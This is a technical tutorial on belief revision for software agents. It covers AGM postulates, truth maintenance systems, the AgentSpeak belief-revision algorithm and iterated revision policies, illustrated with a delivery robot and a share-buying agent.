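AGM contraction has its own six basic postulates, and the most disputed is Recovery:

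K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

An agent that gives up a belief *p* and then accepts it again must get all its old beliefs back. This sounds right for somebody who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds the dollar there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which Recovery seems wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells him that the book is a novel, so he gives up the belief that she had a child, and with it his beliefs about the son and the daughter. He then learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although his only evidence for that was the novel.

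The old beliefs return because of sentences the reader never thought about. His belief set contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" because this follows from "she had a son". The conditional doesn't help to prove that she had a child, so a contraction that removes as little as possible keeps it. Once he accepts that she had a child, the conditional lets him infer again that she had a son, and a similar one lets him infer that she had a daughter.

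A belief base avoids the problem because it never contained the conditionals. It contained "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", and each implies that she had a child, so the agent must remove both to give up the belief that she had a child. When the agent later adds "she had a child", nothing in the base links it to a son or a daughter, so neither earlier belief returns.

The same difference appears if the robot contracts by *c*, keeping its rule, and later hears that the route is clear after all. If it works with its belief set and the original ranks, it has also kept *c → o*, "if the route is clear, the door is open", so it concludes that the door is open. If it works with its base, it has only *o → c* and *c*, and concludes nothing about the door. Recovery matters when an agent gives up a belief without accepting its opposite, as the reader did when he found out about the novel. It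 makes no difference to a robot that immediately adds *¬c*, because every sentence of the form "if *c*, then ..." follows from *¬c*.

Researchers have tried to avoid Recovery without switching to bases, but with little success. One substitute is Core-retainment, under which an agent may remove a sentence only if it contributes in some way to the agent's beliefs implying *p*. For belief sets, Core-retainment implies Recovery, even though it looks weaker. Another attempt, severe withdrawal, which Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied in 2000, compares the entrenchment of *q* directly with that of *p*, the simpler method rejected earlier. As a result, for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other, even if they are as unrelated as a scholar's beliefs that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Finding a plausible contraction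 for belief sets without Recovery is still an open problem.

### Protecting unrelated beliefs

The postulates allow an agent to discard far more than it needs to. As Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, points out, the six basic postulates permit this method:

1. If the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, add it.
2. If it isn't, throw away all the old beliefs and keep only the new sentence and its consequences.

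Freund and Lehmann also note that the postulates don't seem to make an agent keep as many of its beliefs as possible when a new sentence contradicts them. An agent using full meet revision, for example, could satisfy every postulate and still forget its floor plan whenever it found a door closed that it had believed was open.

Parikh's reply is to divide beliefs by subject. A belief set splits into two subjects if some sentence about the first and some sentence about the second, with no basic facts in common, together imply everything in it. He proves that every belief set has a unique finest split. His condition, axiom P, then says that if K = Cn(A, B), where A and B belong to separate subjects, and the new sentence *p* concerns only the subject of A, the agent must revise A by *p* and leave B alone:

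K \* p = (Cn(A) \* p) + B

In Parikh's example, somebody believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful. Finding out that Susan isn't beautiful shouldn't affect the belief about Barbara. Parikh proves that a method can satisfy axiom P together with the six basic postulates, provided that the input and the initial beliefs are each consistent. Such a method can also be fast, because the agent revises only its beliefs about the subjects that the percept concerns. Ordinary partial meet revision can violate axiom P, but *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (Kourousias and Makinson, 2007) shows how to modify it so that it doesn't.

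Axiom P protects the delivery robot's belief about the battery, but it also has the unwelcome effect of making the robot give up the rule *o → c* and go on believing that the door is open. The belief set of *o*, *o → c* and *b* is the same as that of the separate facts *o*, *c* and *b*, so it splits into three subjects: the door, the route and the battery. The observation *¬c* concerns only the route, so the robot can't change its belief about the door. The original ranking, in which a closed door is the least surprising explanation for a blocked route, therefore violates axiom P. The belief set doesn't show that the robot believed *c* only because of the door, so axiom P treats the door and the route as unrelated.

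A different choice of basic facts changes the result. Parikh describes expecting his children, Vikram and Uma, to come home together from a film. If the basic facts are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", then after finding Uma at home he still believes that Vikram is out. If they are "Uma is home" and "either both are home or neither is", he keeps believing the second and concludes that Vikram is home too. The robot's designer could similarly replace *c* with "the route is clear exactly when the door is open". Then *¬c* would involve both the door and this new fact, so axiom P would protect only the battery belief, and the robot could give up *o*. *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (2022) extends the condition to belief sets that split only after such a change of basic facts.

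Parikh also rejects the two supplementary postulates, partly because of cases like this one. The robot believes that the door is open and the lift is broken. It hears that either the door is closed or the lift works, and gives up both beliefs. Then it hears that either the door is open or the lift works. It now knows that the lift works, but it has lost its belief about the door. If it had heard both reports at once, they would have amounted to "the lift works", and under axiom P it would have kept its belief about the door. This difference between hearing the reports in turn and hearing them together violates superexpansion.

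The robot can avoid the conflict by concluding from the first report only that exactly one of its beliefs about the door and the lift is wrong. The second report then shows that the mistake was about the lift, so the robot returns to its original belief about the door. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AGM postulates are compatible with requirements of this kind.

### Missing beliefs and accidents of wording

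A robot that gives up too many beliefs loses some that have nothing to do with the new observation. For example, if it forgets that its battery is charged whenever it finds a closed door, it may drive to the charger unnecessarily. To find this fault, a programmer can log each sentence that a revision removes from the belief base and check whether it belonged to a minimal conflict set, since the robot has no reason to remove any other sentence.

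Dependence on wording is harder to see, because each revision may look reasonable by itself. The programmer can test for it by rewriting the base in an equivalent form, for example by replacing *o ∧ b* with *o* and *b*, and running the same revision again. Any difference in the results is an accident unless the two versions record different reasons for the same beliefs, as Abe's and Bob's do. Storing one fact per sentence prevents many such accidents, but not those caused by the choice of basic facts.

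## Withdrawing conclusions that have lost their support

The robot has accepted *¬c*, "the route is not clear", and given up *o*, "the door is open". Earlier, it had used *o* to conclude *c*, and *c* to conclude *a*, "the parcel will arrive by noon". If it stored *a* as a separate sentence, deleting *o* leaves *a* in the base. A consistency check won't find *a* either, because it contradicts nothing in the base, so the robot will go on telling people to expect the parcel by noon.

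An agent that stored only its original beliefs and derived everything else when needed would not keep conclusions that had lost their support. But deriving takes time, so agents often store conclusions they expect to need again. In AgentSpeak, the language that Jason runs, a plan can add a belief to the base as one of its steps, and Alechina and colleagues report that this makes many plans much easier to write. The agent can't distinguish a stored conclusion from its other beliefs unless it also records the conclusion's justification, meaning the beliefs from which it was derived.

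### Doyle's in and out labels

The standard method for withdrawing unsupported conclusions goes back to Jon Doyle's master's thesis at MIT. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) says the thesis described an independent module that maintains beliefs for a problem-solving program. The program makes the inferences and reports each one to the module, which records it as a justification and works out what to believe. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) gives the central requirement that when a belief changes, the system must redetermine the status of every belief that depends on it.

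Each sentence is either "in", if the agent believes it, or "out", if it doesn't. A sentence that is out isn't necessarily false, since the agent may just have no reason to believe it. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a simple justification in this system as having an in-list and an out-list. The justification is valid when everything on its in-list is in and everything on its out-list is out. A sentence is in when it has a valid justification. The out-list lets the agent believe something because it has no evidence to the contrary.

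For the robot, let *r* be "the camera reported an open door at 9:15" and *f* be "that report was false". The justifications are:

| Belief | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| *o*: the door is open | *r* | *f* |
| *c*: the route is clear | *o*, *o → c* | empty |
| *a*: the parcel will arrive by noon | *c*, *c → a* | empty |

The report *r* and the two rules have justifications with both lists empty, so they are always in. Nothing supports *f*, so it is out, and *o*, *c* and *a* are in.

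When *¬c* arrives and the robot accepts it, the system finds that *c* and *¬c* are both in. It traces the contradiction back through the justifications, looking for beliefs that rest on a non-empty out-list, because it can undo those, and finds only *o*. The system adds a justification for *f*, so *f* comes in and the justification for *o* stops being valid. Then *o* goes out, followed by *c* and *a*. If *a* had had a second justification, for example that another robot was taking the parcel by the lift, *a* would have stayed in.

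If the rule *o → c* also had an out-list containing "there is a trolley in the doorway", the system could have resolved the contradiction by giving up the rule instead. Doyle and Wellman criticise the usual techniques for choosing arbitrarily what to give up. A designer can avoid arbitrary choices by supplying an ordering of the kind described in the previous step.

The system keeps the justifications of beliefs that are out. If *c* comes back in later, so does *a*, and the robot doesn't have to repeat the inference. De Kleer uses a puzzle with three two-way choices and some time-consuming calculations to show how much work such records can save. Trying every combination takes 24 of these calculations. A search that backs up whenever it reaches a contradiction takes 14, and the program can avoid eight of those if it records what it has worked out and why.

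A belief can still have a justification after losing its outside support, because two beliefs can justify each other. Suppose the robot also infers from the route being clear that other robots are using it, and counts their use of it as a reason to think the route is clear. When *o* goes out, each of these two beliefs still has the other as a justification. Doyle's system therefore requires well-founded support, which means that a chain of justifications must lead back to something outside the circle.

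### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. A robot comparing "the door was closed" with "the sensor has failed" would have to relabel its beliefs each time it switched from one explanation to the other. De Kleer adds that a single belief may change between "in" and "out" many times while the system resolves a series of contradictions.

His alternative records, for each belief, the sets of assumptions from which it follows. Suppose that the robot makes three assumptions:

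- O: its record of the door is right.
- R: the rule *o → c* holds.
- W: the range sensor works.

The label of *o* is {O}. Both *c* and *a* have the label {O, R}, if the robot treats the rule *c → a* as certain, and *¬c* has the label {W}. Since *c* and *¬c* can't both be true, the system stores {O, R, W} as a nogood, a combination of assumptions that it knows to be contradictory. It deletes no beliefs. The robot can still make any two of the three assumptions:

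| Assumptions | Is the door open? | Is the route clear? | Will the parcel arrive by noon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O and R | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| O and W | Yes | No | No support |
| R and W | The nogood rules out O | No | No support |

To find out whether *a* holds, the robot checks that it currently makes the assumptions in *a*'s label. When it gives up O, *c* and *a* lose their support at once, without the robot having to follow a chain of justifications. If a technician later finds that the sensor was broken, the robot gives up W, restores O, and believes *c* and *a* again. Circular reasons can't sustain a belief, because two beliefs that support only each other have empty labels.

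With 1,000 assumptions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, but the system stores only the smallest sets that support each belief and the smallest contradictory sets. De Kleer considers the system practical even at that size, as long as contradictions show up in small sets. Labels can still become very long. In the earlier example of a route with ten doors and two separate reports on each, the label for "the route is clear" would contain 1,024 sets.

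De Kleer came to this design partly through programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Each assumption in such a program is that a particular component works, and the program has to keep track of several contradictory explanations at once to decide what to measure next. The design would help the robot in the same way while it was still diagnosing a blocked route. Once the robot has to drive somewhere, it needs a single set of beliefs to act on.

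### An algorithm for AgentSpeak agents

Alechina and colleagues designed an algorithm for AgentSpeak that keeps one set of beliefs and combines the records of a truth maintenance system with a preference ordering. The belief base contains only simple facts and their negations, and plans derive new facts from old ones.

The algorithm represents the base as a graph of beliefs and justifications. When a plan adds *c* because the robot believes *o*, the graph gains the justification (*c*, [*o*]). The list in square brackets, called the support, contains the beliefs in the plan's condition and any new belief that triggered the plan. Arrows run from each supporting belief to the justification, and from the justification to the conclusion. A percept, a message or an initial belief gets a justification with an empty support, such as (*o*, [ ]). Each non-empty support has a least preferred member,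 the belief the agent would give up first.

To contract by a belief A, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. Delete every justification that has A in its support.
2. Go through the justifications for A. If the support is empty, delete the justification. Otherwise, contract by the least preferred member of the support, using the same three steps.
3. Delete A.

Suppose the robot's graph contains (*o*, [ ]), (*c*, [*o*]) and (*a*, [*c*]), and the robot contracts by *c*. It deletes (*a*, [*c*]), contracts by *o*, and then deletes *c*. It has to remove *o* because its plan could otherwise derive *c* again. This leaves *a* in the base with no justification. The algorithm has a reason-maintenance setting that also removes such beliefs, along with anything that depended only on them.

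The preferences come from two formulas:

pref(A) = max{qual(j) : j is a justification for A}

qual(j) = min{pref(B) : B is in the support of j}

A belief has the quality of its best justification, and a justification has the quality of its weakest supporting belief. When a justification has no supporting beliefs, the designer assigns its quality directly, for example by ranking percepts above messages. Jason's proposed default used this ranking and preferred newer information when two beliefs had similar sources.

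Revision by A uses contraction in a loop:

1. Add A to the base.
2. Run all the plans that apply, so that the consequences of A appear.
3. While the base contains a belief and its negation, contract by the less preferred of the two.

The Levi identity, which removes *¬p* before adding *p*, doesn't work for this kind of agent. Suppose a robot believes *c* and has a plan that derives *¬c* from *¬o*. A classical reasoner could work backwards from *c* to *o*, but the robot's plans run in only one direction, so *o* isn't in its base. Contracting by *o* therefore removes nothing, and when the robot adds *¬o*, it derives *¬c* and is left with a contradiction. The robot can avoid this by adding *¬o* first and repairing its beliefs afterwards.

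### A message against a percept

Alechina and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an agent that buys shares. Another agent tells it that company 1's sales are up. The buyer trusts that agent and believes that company 1 is well managed, so it uses one of its plans to conclude that the company is good to buy. A news service then reports that company 2's shares have risen by 10 points. The buyer treats authenticated news as a percept and believes that the two companies are rivals, so it uses another plan to conclude that company 1 is not good to buy.

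The published example has no numbers, but the formulas are easier to follow with some:

| Belief | Source | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1's sales are up | Message | 2 |
| Company 1 is well managed | Initial belief | 4 |
| The sender is trustworthy | Initial belief | 4 |
| Company 2's shares are up | Percept | 5 |
| The companies are rivals | Initial belief | 4 |
| Company 1 is good to buy | Derived from sales, management and trust | min(2, 4, 4) = 2 |
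| Company 1 is not good to buy | Derived from the share price and the rivalry | min(5, 4) = 4 |

The algorithm contracts by "good to buy", the weaker of the two contradictory beliefs. A percept does not automatically override existing beliefs. If the buyer had heard about the rivalry in a message of preference 1, "not good to buy" would also have had preference 1, and the algorithm would have contracted by it instead.

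In the second step of the contraction, the buyer stops believing that company 1's sales are up, because the message about sales is the weakest support for "good to buy". This effect is less welcome, since a rise in a rival's share price is poor evidence that company 1's sales are not up. The mistake may lie in the plan that treats a rival's good news as a reason not to buy, but the algorithm never changes plans, so it has to give up a belief instead.

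### What the algorithm costs and guarantees

A contraction takes O(kr + n) time, where n is the number of beliefs in the base, r is the number of plans, and k is the largest number of beliefs in any support. Alechina, Jago and Logan derive this bound in *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction* by counting pointers. Each justification has one pointer from its conclusion and at most k from the beliefs in its support, and the algorithm deletes each pointer once. This takes at most r(k + 1) steps for justifications that have a support, plus a number proportional to n for the rest. With 50 plans, 200 beliefs and at most four beliefs in any support, the total is about 450 steps. Calculating the preferences adds O(n log n + kr), mainly for sorting.

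Their count assumes that each rule produces one justification. A plan with a variable, such as "if a company's sales are up, it is good to buy", produces one for every company it applies to. For a buyer that follows 1,000 companies, r has to include all of those justifications.

Contraction takes little computation only because the agent's logic is weak. From "if the door is open, call the dispatcher" and "if the door is not open, call the dispatcher", a person would conclude that the robot should call the dispatcher either way, but this agent concludes nothing until it knows whether the door is open. Within that logic, contraction satisfies all the basic AGM postulates except Recovery, which also failed for belief bases in the previous step. The agent could satisfy Recovery by saving its beliefs before each contraction and restoring them if the next operation adds the same belief again.

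Revision satisfies all the basic postulates except Success. *Preference-Based Belief Revision for Rule-Based Agents* (Alechina, Jago and Logan, 2012) illustrates this with a wine example. An agent believes that Château Lafite is in Pauillac, that Pauillac is in Bordeaux, and that Bordeaux is in France, so it concludes that the château is not in Australia. Then somebody tells it that Château Lafite is in Tasmania, and it derives that the château is in Australia. If the agent prefers its initial beliefs to messages, it removes this new conclusion along with the message, which is the conclusion's weakest support. Success fails because the agent no longer believes the new information after the revision. This is an advantage for an agent that receives unreliable messages. A designer who wants Success can rank newer information above older, provided that no single fact leads to a contradiction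 through the agent's own rules.

Alechina and colleagues also prove that the algorithm removes a set of beliefs with the least "worth", where a set's worth is that of its most preferred member. Any successful contraction by A has to remove A, so the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm removes nothing the agent prefers to A. The algorithm may still remove more beliefs than necessary, though they report that an extended version avoids this and still runs in polynomial time.

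### Whether to keep a belief without its reasons

Suppose the share buyer still believes that company 1 is good to buy, then learns that the company has fired a crooked chief executive. The buyer gives up the belief that the company is well managed. In the reason-maintenance setting, the buyer also drops the belief that the company is good to buy, but in the coherence setting the buyer keeps that belief because nothing contradicts it.

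The two settings correspond to two theories of rational belief. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) defines the foundations theory as the view that an agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory justification for it. Under the coherence theory, which AGM follows, the agent should change its beliefs as little as possible, so it need not give up a conclusion when it loses a reason for it.

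Alechina and colleagues consider reason maintenance clearly better for the share buyer. The buyer's opinion of the company was only as good as the facts behind it, and acting on it would cost money.

Coherence does better than reason maintenance when an agent's records are incomplete. Suppose another robot told the delivery robot that there is a charger in room 14, and the delivery robot has charged its battery there every night since. The delivery robot then learns that the sender was unreliable. If it never recorded its own visits as a justification, reason maintenance deletes its belief about the charger, even though the robot has confirmed that belief dozens of times, while the coherence setting keeps it.

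*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Different settings of the algorithm still give different results on the same graph, so a designer has to choose between them. One sensible choice is to use reason maintenance for conclusions the agent's own plans derived, where the records are complete, and coherence for beliefs from elsewhere.

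### Plans, intentions and current platforms

The algorithm also leaves the rules of any ontology the agent uses unchanged, as it does plans, and assumes that those rules are consistent. It doesn't revise intentions either, so if the robot intends to drive through the door and then gives up *o*, the intention remains. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which a traveller who learns that his colleague has left London must also drop his plan to fly there. However, each belief the algorithm deletes creates an event in Jason, so a programmer can write a plan that responds by dropping the intention.

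In 2006, Alechina and colleagues announced that later releases of Jason would include the algorithm as an alternative version of brf, the belief revision method. A programmer who wants this kind of maintenance still has to replace Jason's default revision method. Jason also accepts rules in the belief base and evaluates them only when a plan needs the answer. If the programmer writes "the route is clear if the door is open" as such a rule, the robot never stores *c*, so it can't go on believing *c* after it stops believing that the door is open.

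*Belief Operations for Motivated BDI Agents* (Krümpelmann, Thimm and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar approach in a system built on the Jadex platform. Each agent stores the information it has received, with its source and time, and computes its beliefs from this information. In the paper's murder mystery example, the investigator Alice believes that anyone who threatened the victim and has no alibi is the murderer. A witness says he overheard the victim's husband, Bob, threatening her, so Alice suspects Bob. When the witness later confirms Bob's alibi, Alice recomputes her beliefs and no longer concludes that Bob did it. She doesn't need a record of how she reached that conclusion, but she has to repeat the computation whenever she learns something, which could be slow for a robot that receives ten readings a second.

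### Orphaned beliefs and long chains of removals

A conclusion that has lost its support is easiest to notice when the agent acts on it. For example, the robot may still be promising the parcel by noon while it looks for another way round a closed door. A programmer can search for unsupported conclusions by tracing each derived belief back through its justifications and checking that it leads to a percept, a message or an initial belief. The trace should follow whole chains, because the reason-maintenance setting of the AgentSpeak algorithm removes a belief only when it has no justifications left. Two beliefs that justify each other will therefore remain even after they lose all their other support.

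Reason maintenance can also remove too much at once. Suppose the robot's battery reading changes from 81 to 80 per cent. If the robot deletes the old reading first, it loses "there is enough charge for this delivery" and everything that depends on it, then derives it all again from the new reading. The final beliefs are right, but each deletion creates an event, and one of those events may trigger a plan that cancels the delivery. The robot would then stop and restart every time the battery dropped by one per cent. The fault appears in a log of how many beliefs each revision removes, as a burst of deletions followed by nearly identical additions. The robot can prevent this by adding the new reading and deriving its consequences before deleting the old one, so that "there is enough charge" always has a justification.

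## Revising repeatedly as observations keep coming

The robot has accepted *¬c*, "the route is not clear", and concluded that the door is closed. A minute later, its camera shows that the door is open, though nobody has touched it. If the robot accepts this observation too, should it still believe that the route is not clear?

The AGM postulates don't settle this. They require the robot to believe whatever holds in the most plausible states that fit a percept. Booth and Meyer (2011) point out in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* that this determines which states come first in the new ordering but leaves the order of the others open. The robot now needs that order, because the door is open in two states, one with a clear route and one without, and its answer depends on which ranks lower. Two robots with the same beliefs after the first percept could therefore disagree after the second.

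### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

In 1997 Darwiche and Pearl proposed four postulates for a sequence of revisions. Each can be stated as a condition on beliefs or, equivalently, as a condition on the ordering of states. In the table, the agent learns *p* first and *q* second.

| | Requirement on beliefs | Requirement on the ordering when the agent learns *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If *q* implies *p*, learning *p* and then *q* has the same result as learning *q* alone. | States in which *p* is true keep their order among themselves. |
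| 2 | If *q* contradicts *p*, learning *p* and then *q* has the same result as learning *q* alone. | States in which *p* is false keep their order among themselves. |
| 3 | If learning *q* alone would make the agent believe *p*, it also believes *p* after learning *p* and then *q*. | A *p* state that was more plausible than a *¬p* state stays more plausible. |
| 4 | If learning *q* alone would not make the agent believe *¬p*, neither does learning *p* and then *q*. | A *p* state that was at least as plausible as a *¬p* state stays so. |

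Full meet revision can violate the first two. *Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) describes a version in which the agent ranks the most plausible states that fit the percept first and treats all others as equally implausible. Suppose the robot starts with its original ranks: 0 if the door is open and the route clear, 1 if the door is closed and the route blocked, 2 if the door is open and the route blocked, and 3 if the door is closed and the route clear.

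The robot violates the first postulate if it hears "the door is closed or the route is blocked", and then "only one of those is true". The second message implies the first. If the robot had heard only the second, it would have concluded that the door is open and the route is blocked, since that state has rank 2 and the alternative has rank 3. But the first message gave those two states the same rank, so the robot can't tell which is true.

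A false alarm violates the second postulate. The robot hears that the route is not clear, then that it is. If it had heard only the second message, it would believe that the door is open. After the false alarm, the two clear-route states are equally plausible, so the robot has no opinion about the door.

The second postulate also shows why an agent has to store more than its beliefs. For example, two robots may both believe the route is clear, while the first believes the door is open and the second believes it is closed. Both accept a message that the door is closed and the route is not clear, so their beliefs become identical. Then both learn that the route is clear after all. The postulate requires the first robot to believe again that the door is open, and the second to believe that it is closed. But a function that takes only a belief set and a percept would give both robots the same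 answer. Freund and Lehmann noticed this clash with AGM, and Friedman and Halpern explain that it disappears if the postulates apply to the agent's whole state, including its ranking.

According to Hunter and Delgrande, many AGM methods violate the postulates when an agent simply applies the methods to one observation after another. Their own method, which traces each observation back to the agent's initial beliefs, always satisfies the postulates. In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, Thielscher and Son (2026) extend the postulates to agents that have beliefs about each other's beliefs. The simple full meet operator they define for this setting satisfies all but one.

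### Three policies on the same table

**Natural revision**, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, takes only the most plausible states that fit the new observation and moves them to the front of the plausibility order. All other states keep their old order.

**Lexicographic revision**, which Nayak introduced, moves every state that fits the percept ahead of every state that doesn't, and keeps the old order within each group.

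**Spohn's conditionalization** uses the rank numbers themselves. The designer chooses a firmness α, which is the rank that *¬p* will have afterwards. The new rank of a state *w* is

- old rank of *w* − rank of *p*, if *p* is true in *w*
- old rank of *w* − rank of *¬p* + α, if *p* is false in *w*.

Here is what each policy does when the robot learns *¬c* and then *o*, each with a firmness of 1. For the first two policies, only the order of the numbers matters.

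| State | Start | Natural: after *¬c*, after *o* | Lexicographic: after *¬c*, after *o* | Conditionalization: after *¬c*, after *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, clear | 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Closed, not clear | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Open, not clear | 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Closed, clear | 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 5 |

After *¬c*, all three policies lead the robot to believe that the door is closed and the route is not clear. After *o*, natural revision leads it to believe that the route is clear, lexicographic revision leads it to believe that the route is not clear, and conditionalization leaves it undecided. If the designer had given *¬c* a firmness of 2, conditionalization would have given the same result as lexicographic revision.

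Natural revision has returned the robot to its starting ranks, as if it had never received *¬c*. Friedman and Halpern explain that when a percept contradicts an agent's beliefs, natural revision cancels the effect of the observations made since its beliefs were last consistent with that percept. This can destroy unrelated information. If the robot had also learned which lifts were working during that minute, it would lose that too.

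Darwiche and Pearl objected to natural revision with a similar example. Someone sees an animal that looks like a bird, and then sees that it is red. An expert then says it isn't a bird. Natural revision makes the observer stop believing that the animal is red, although the expert said nothing about its colour. Yet natural revision satisfies all four postulates. Booth and Meyer therefore add a stronger one, which Jin and Thielscher proposed independently. If learning *q* alone would leave *p* possible, then learning *p* and then *q* must leave the agent believing *p*.

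Under conditionalization, a report that confirms a belief can weaken it. If the robot already believes *p* with firmness 5 and a second report assigns *p* firmness 1, the robot becomes less sure of *p*. An early version of Darwiche and Pearl's method avoids this by leaving the ranks unchanged when the agent already believes the observation, and otherwise using a firmness of 1. Friedman and Halpern question why a new belief should always get the minimum firmness, and find no particular choice of firmness well motivated.

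### When the order of reports matters

Now give the robot the same two percepts in the opposite order.

| Policy | *¬c*, then *o* | *o*, then *¬c* |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Open, clear | Closed, not clear |
| Lexicographic | Open, not clear | Open, not clear |
| Conditionalization, firmness 1 | Open, undecided about the route | Closed, not clear |

If both percepts are true and nothing has moved, the door is open and the route is not clear. Only lexicographic revision reaches these conclusions whichever percept arrives first. Under natural revision, the two orders lead to opposite beliefs about both the door and the route.

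Even under lexicographic revision, the order of the reports affects the ranks below the first. If the robot later learned that at least one of the two reports was wrong, it would reject the earlier one. This is sensible if newer reports are more reliable, but not if the camera happened to respond before the range sensor.

The result of conditionalization depends on the order of the reports because the firmness sets where *p* ends up, regardless of earlier reports. The rule described earlier for repeated noisy reports avoids this because it adds a fixed amount for each report, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

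If several percepts arrive in the same cycle, the agent needn't put them in any order. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) extends natural, restrained and lexicographic revision to several inputs at once by combining orderings. (Restrained revision is a compromise between the other two, described below.)

### Keeping the history or a summary

An agent could avoid choosing a new ranking by storing every percept and working out its beliefs from the whole sequence. Daniel Lehmann proposed a theory of this kind in 1995. Under all three policies above, the agent instead stores only its current ranking, uses it to revise its beliefs when a percept arrives, and then replaces it with a new one.

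A ranking can lose information, as it did when natural revision returned it to its starting point. It can also be enormous, because the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact. *Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore, 2024) reports that a sequence of lexicographic revisions is the most compact of the four common ways to represent a ranking. To compare two states, the robot checks the reports from latest to earliest until it finds one that is true in only one of the states, which is then the more plausible. If there is no such report, the two states are equally plausible.

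The sequence still grows, so the robot needs to know which reports it can delete. If it began with all states ranked equally, it can delete its oldest report without changing the ranking when the truth or falsity of the later reports always determines whether the oldest is true. For example, if the robot learned "the door is open exactly when the route is clear", then *o*, then *c*, the first report is redundant because its truth depends only on whether *o* and *c* are true. With only two informative reports, the older one is redundant only if the newer one is equivalent to it or to its negation.

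Checking whether a report is redundant is coNP-complete even with two reports, so no known method is fast in every case. Liberatore (2025) proves in *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* that mixing revision policies makes the check harder still. A robot can still safely handle simple cases, such as deleting an old report when an identical one arrives.

### Which policies reach the truth

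*Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) studies an agent that receives an endless stream of reports about an unchanging world. The paper first assumes that every report is true and that every observable truth is eventually reported. The agent succeeds if, from some point on, it always believes that the world is in its true state and no other. A policy is universal if, with a suitable starting ranking, it succeeds on every problem that any method can solve.

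They compared natural revision, lexicographic revision and conditioning, which deletes every state that conflicts with a report.

| Policy | All reports true | Some errors, all later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Universal | Not universal |
| Lexicographic | Universal | Universal |
| Natural | Not universal | Not universal |

The results for errors assume that the agent can observe the negation of anything it can observe. Without this assumption, some problems with infinitely many states require a starting ranking in which every state has a more plausible one.

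A small example shows how natural revision fails. Suppose the robot can detect cleaners or visitors on a floor, but never their absence. There may be only cleaners, only visitors, or both. If there are only cleaners, no report will ever rule out "both", so the robot can find the truth only if it ranks "only cleaners" above "both" from the start. The same goes for "only visitors". But if both are there, each report of cleaners moves "only cleaners" to the top of the ranking, and each report of visitors moves "only visitors" to the top, so the robot never concludes that both are present. With lexicographic revision, the robot would conclude this after one report of each.

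Baltag and colleagues also state that natural revision fails when the agent can observe negations. Their four-state example doesn't support this, because it includes no negative reports. In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) prove that natural revision succeeds in this setting if there are finitely many states and all reports are true. The robot can start by treating all states as equally plausible. The true state then stays among the most plausible after every true report, and every other state falls behind it when a report contradicts that other state. The negative result still holds for some problems with infinitely many states.

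Errors remove even this guarantee. Suppose the door is open and the route is not clear, and the robot starts with all four states equal. It receives these reports:

1. The route is clear (wrong).
2. The door is closed (wrong).
3. The door is open (correct).
4. The route is not clear (correct, and repeated forever).

Under natural revision, the robot ends up believing that the route is not clear but never forms a belief about whether the door is open. The two blocked-route states start out tied, and neither report about the door breaks the tie. Under lexicographic revision, the third report puts the open-door state ahead, so the robot ends up believing the true state.

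Conditioning fails sooner. The first wrong report deletes the true state, and nothing can bring it back.

Lexicographic revision handles errors well because a correction erases the error completely. Revising by *p*, then by any other reports, then by *¬p* gives the same ranking as if *p* had never arrived. The first revision changes only the order between *p* states and *¬p* states, and the last one sets that order again.

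These guarantees have no time limit, and they require the errors to stop, so they don't cover a sensor that never stops making occasional mistakes.

### No policy suits every source

Lexicographic revision has its own counterexample. A visitor to a wildlife park sees that a distant creature is red. A local tells her that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature comes closer and is clearly not a bird. Under lexicographic revision, the visitor keeps the local's rule because it is newer than her first observation, and concludes that the creature isn't red. Booth and Meyer think she should trust what she saw and reject the rule.

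Their restrained revision gives that answer. It moves the best-fitting states to the front, as natural revision does, and otherwise uses the percept only to break ties. In the bird example it also keeps the belief that the animal is red, because the observer had no earlier opinion about its colour.

But restrained revision gives a doubtful answer in a case from Darwiche and Pearl. A detective believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. She receives persuasive evidence against John, then against Mary. Under restrained revision, she concludes that only Mary did it. Darwiche and Pearl think she should suspect both, as she would under lexicographic revision.

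The two cases differ in the quality of the sources. The local's remark was weaker evidence than what the visitor saw, while the evidence against John was as good as the evidence against Mary. A policy based only on the order of reports can't distinguish the two cases, so Booth and Meyer propose choosing the policy to suit the context. Conditionalization lets a designer make this choice for each percept, for example by giving a camera image a firmness of 3 and a passer-by's remark a firmness of 1.

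Liberatore compares ten revision policies by the plausibility rankings they can produce. Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision can all reverse a ranking completely, but they cannot make two states equal once one is more plausible than the other. Suppose the robot ranks a closed door as a likelier obstacle than a trolley, and new evidence suggests that they are equally common. No sequence of percepts can produce that tie under these three policies. Full meet revision can produce it, but loses other distinctions. None of the ten policies can turn every ranking into every other, and Liberatore finds that more than thirty years of proposals have produced no policy that is best overall.

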